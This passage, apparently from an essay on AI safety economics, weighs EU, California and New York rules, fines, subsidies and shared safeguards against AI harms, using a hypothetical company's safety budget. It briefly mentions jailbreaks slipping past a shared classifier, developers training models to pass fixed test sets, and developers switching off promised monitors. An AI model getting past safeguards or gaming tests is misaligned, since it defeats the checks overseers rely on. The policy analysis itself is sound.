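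The EU AI Act's *Article 55* goes further for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers must attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The fines in *Article 101* became available on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, according to RiskTemplate's *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations compliance 2026*. A company that adapts someone else's model does not automatically take on these duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

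High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include AI for recruitment, education and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The Act's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to detect and resist inputs designed to make the model fail (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the duties for general-purpose models did not change.

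The delay could lead a company to hurry to release a high-risk system before the deadline, then hesitate to redesign it, even if the redesign would make it safer. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until the company significantly changes its design, unless it is intended for use by public authorities.

The same regulation added the ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and ways to detect abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. This standard rises as safeguards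 improve, so an optional protection can become a legal duty when a cheaper and better classifier becomes available. The standard's flexibility also leaves companies uncertain about which safeguards are enough.

California and New York apply their strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

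Both states can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025) also penalizes missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. A developer's voluntary promise in its framework to run a monitor can therefore become enforceable. But neither law specifies how much protection the framework must provide, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

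The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would not deter a developer with $10 billion in revenue from switching off a promised monitor that costs $20 million a year. In the EU, a developer of that size could face a fine of $300 million. Legislators considered stronger penalties. The California Assembly records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation.

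Publishing frameworks can still affect spending indirectly. Customers can compare developers' frameworks, and a victim's lawyer can show that a developer ignored its own framework. New York's law does not let victims sue developers for violating it, but it leaves victims' other legal rights intact.

### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

A minimum standard works even when the company could never pay for the harm, but the regulator has to set it at the right level. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak standard can lower total investment in safety, although Tsoy finds that a standard never does. Someone also has to check that companies comply. In the Bank of Canada's model, where customers cannot see how much a firm spends, a minimum corrects underinvestment only because the regulator can enforce it.

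The fine and the chance of detection together determine whether a company complies. Fernhill saves $306,000 a year by spending $347,000 on safeguards instead of $900,000. If an auditor would catch it one year in five, the fine must exceed $1.53 million to cancel that saving. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that the EU's rules for high-risk systems cap fines on small companies at the lower of two limits. For Fernhill, with an income of $10 million, that limit is $300,000, slightly less than it saves in a year, so the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

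Other penalties give Fernhill a stronger reason to spend on safeguards. Regulators can take a product off the market, which could cost Fernhill its whole income. If Fernhill built both the model and the assistant, the EU's AI Office could also charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily income for each day Fernhill ignored an order. The maximum is about $1,400 a day, or $500,000 a year, which is more than Fernhill saves by underspending.

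Subsidies punish no one, but they can reward the wrong level of protection. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to a Japanese scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. Companies can declare that they meet the three-star level after a security expert confirms it, while four stars require certification by an outside body. In the model, companies join so that customers do not exclude them, and they seek a higher rating only if it brings in enough extra business.

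Suppose three stars cost a company $100,000 and bring in $150,000, while four stars cost $300,000 and bring in $380,000. The company gains $50,000 from three stars and $80,000 from four, so it chooses four. If the government pays $50,000 towards three stars only, the gain from three stars rises to $100,000, so the company chooses three. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap". Their evidence is a simulation, since the scheme is new. The government can avoid the trap by paying the same $50,000 at either level, which keeps four stars the better choice.

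### Sharing the cost of safeguards

A government or industry group can also make safeguards cheaper by helping companies share them. A company a tenth of Fernhill's size could not justify spending $500,000 a year to maintain its own probe cascade, because it expects to lose only $200,000 a year. If fifty such companies used the same downloadable model and shared one cascade, each would pay $10,000 a year for maintenance and about $5,000 for computing. Each company would recover its share of the cost if the cascade prevented 7.5 percent of its expected loss.

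Each company would still prefer the other forty-nine to pay. A mandatory charge is one solution to this kind of free riding. New York's law bars large developers from operating in the state unless they pay a share of the cost of the state office that supervises them, and a similar charge could fund common classifiers and tests. California is also planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Small companies could use it for safety tests that they cannot afford to run themselves.

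Sharing safeguards also makes caution less risky commercially. Suppose a strict filter drives 3 percent of Fernhill's customers to a competitor, which costs Fernhill $300,000 a year. If the main competitors run the same filter, most of those customers have no reason to leave.

A jailbreak that gets past a shared classifier will get past it at every company that uses it, which is the kind of correlated loss that insurers fear. Companies can reduce this risk by adding different safeguards of their own, such as limits on what agents may do. Shared test sets also need some secret questions that change regularly, or developers can train their models to pass.

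Incident reports become much more useful when companies pool them. Fernhill expects a serious agent incident only once in twenty years, but two hundred companies with the same risk would together see about ten a year. That would be enough to estimate the frequency to within roughly a third after one year and a sixth after four. Insurers could use these estimates to set premiums. From 2028, New York will publish a yearly summary of the serious incidents that developers report, without naming the developers, and California law provides for a similar report. But both laws cover only the most serious incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so a company that wants to know how often assistants leak customer records will need another source.

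### Paperwork, small companies and slower adoption

Critics of these rules worry that companies will spend money on proving compliance instead of on protection. If a company spends $100,000 of a fixed $347,000 safety budget on compliance documents, its chance of an incident rises from 8.9 to 11.5 percent. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Regulators can reduce this problem by testing results instead of prescribing which filter to use. For example, they can ask how often outside attackers got past a filter and how many harmless requests it blocked.

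Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies. A $200,000 audit costs Fernhill 2 percent of its income, but a developer with $500 million in income only 0.04 percent. This is why the American laws put their heaviest duties on large developers, and why the EU gives smaller ones simplified forms and priority in a planned EU-level "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out products under official supervision. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade association for small technology companies, welcomes the change but says the benefit depends on whether small companies can get into the sandbox.

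A small company's product can still cause harm if the company is exempt. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws. Shared safeguards address this better than exemptions because they lower a small company's costs without reducing protection for its users and others.

The remaining objection is that any rule that makes AI more expensive delays its benefits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a related complaint from New York's governor that the state's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". A company that cannot tell what the law requires may abandon a useful product to avoid breaking it.

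Some slowing is desirable. If a product earns $500,000 a year and does $800,000 of harm to other people that no affordable safeguard can prevent, society is better off without it, unless it also benefits people who do not pay for it. The health benefits of a free medical assistant, for example, might be worth far more than its income, and a rule that charged its developer for every mistake without crediting those benefits could wrongly shut it down. A government could instead subsidise the safeguards and leave the liability in place, so that the company stays in business and still has a reason to prevent mistakes.
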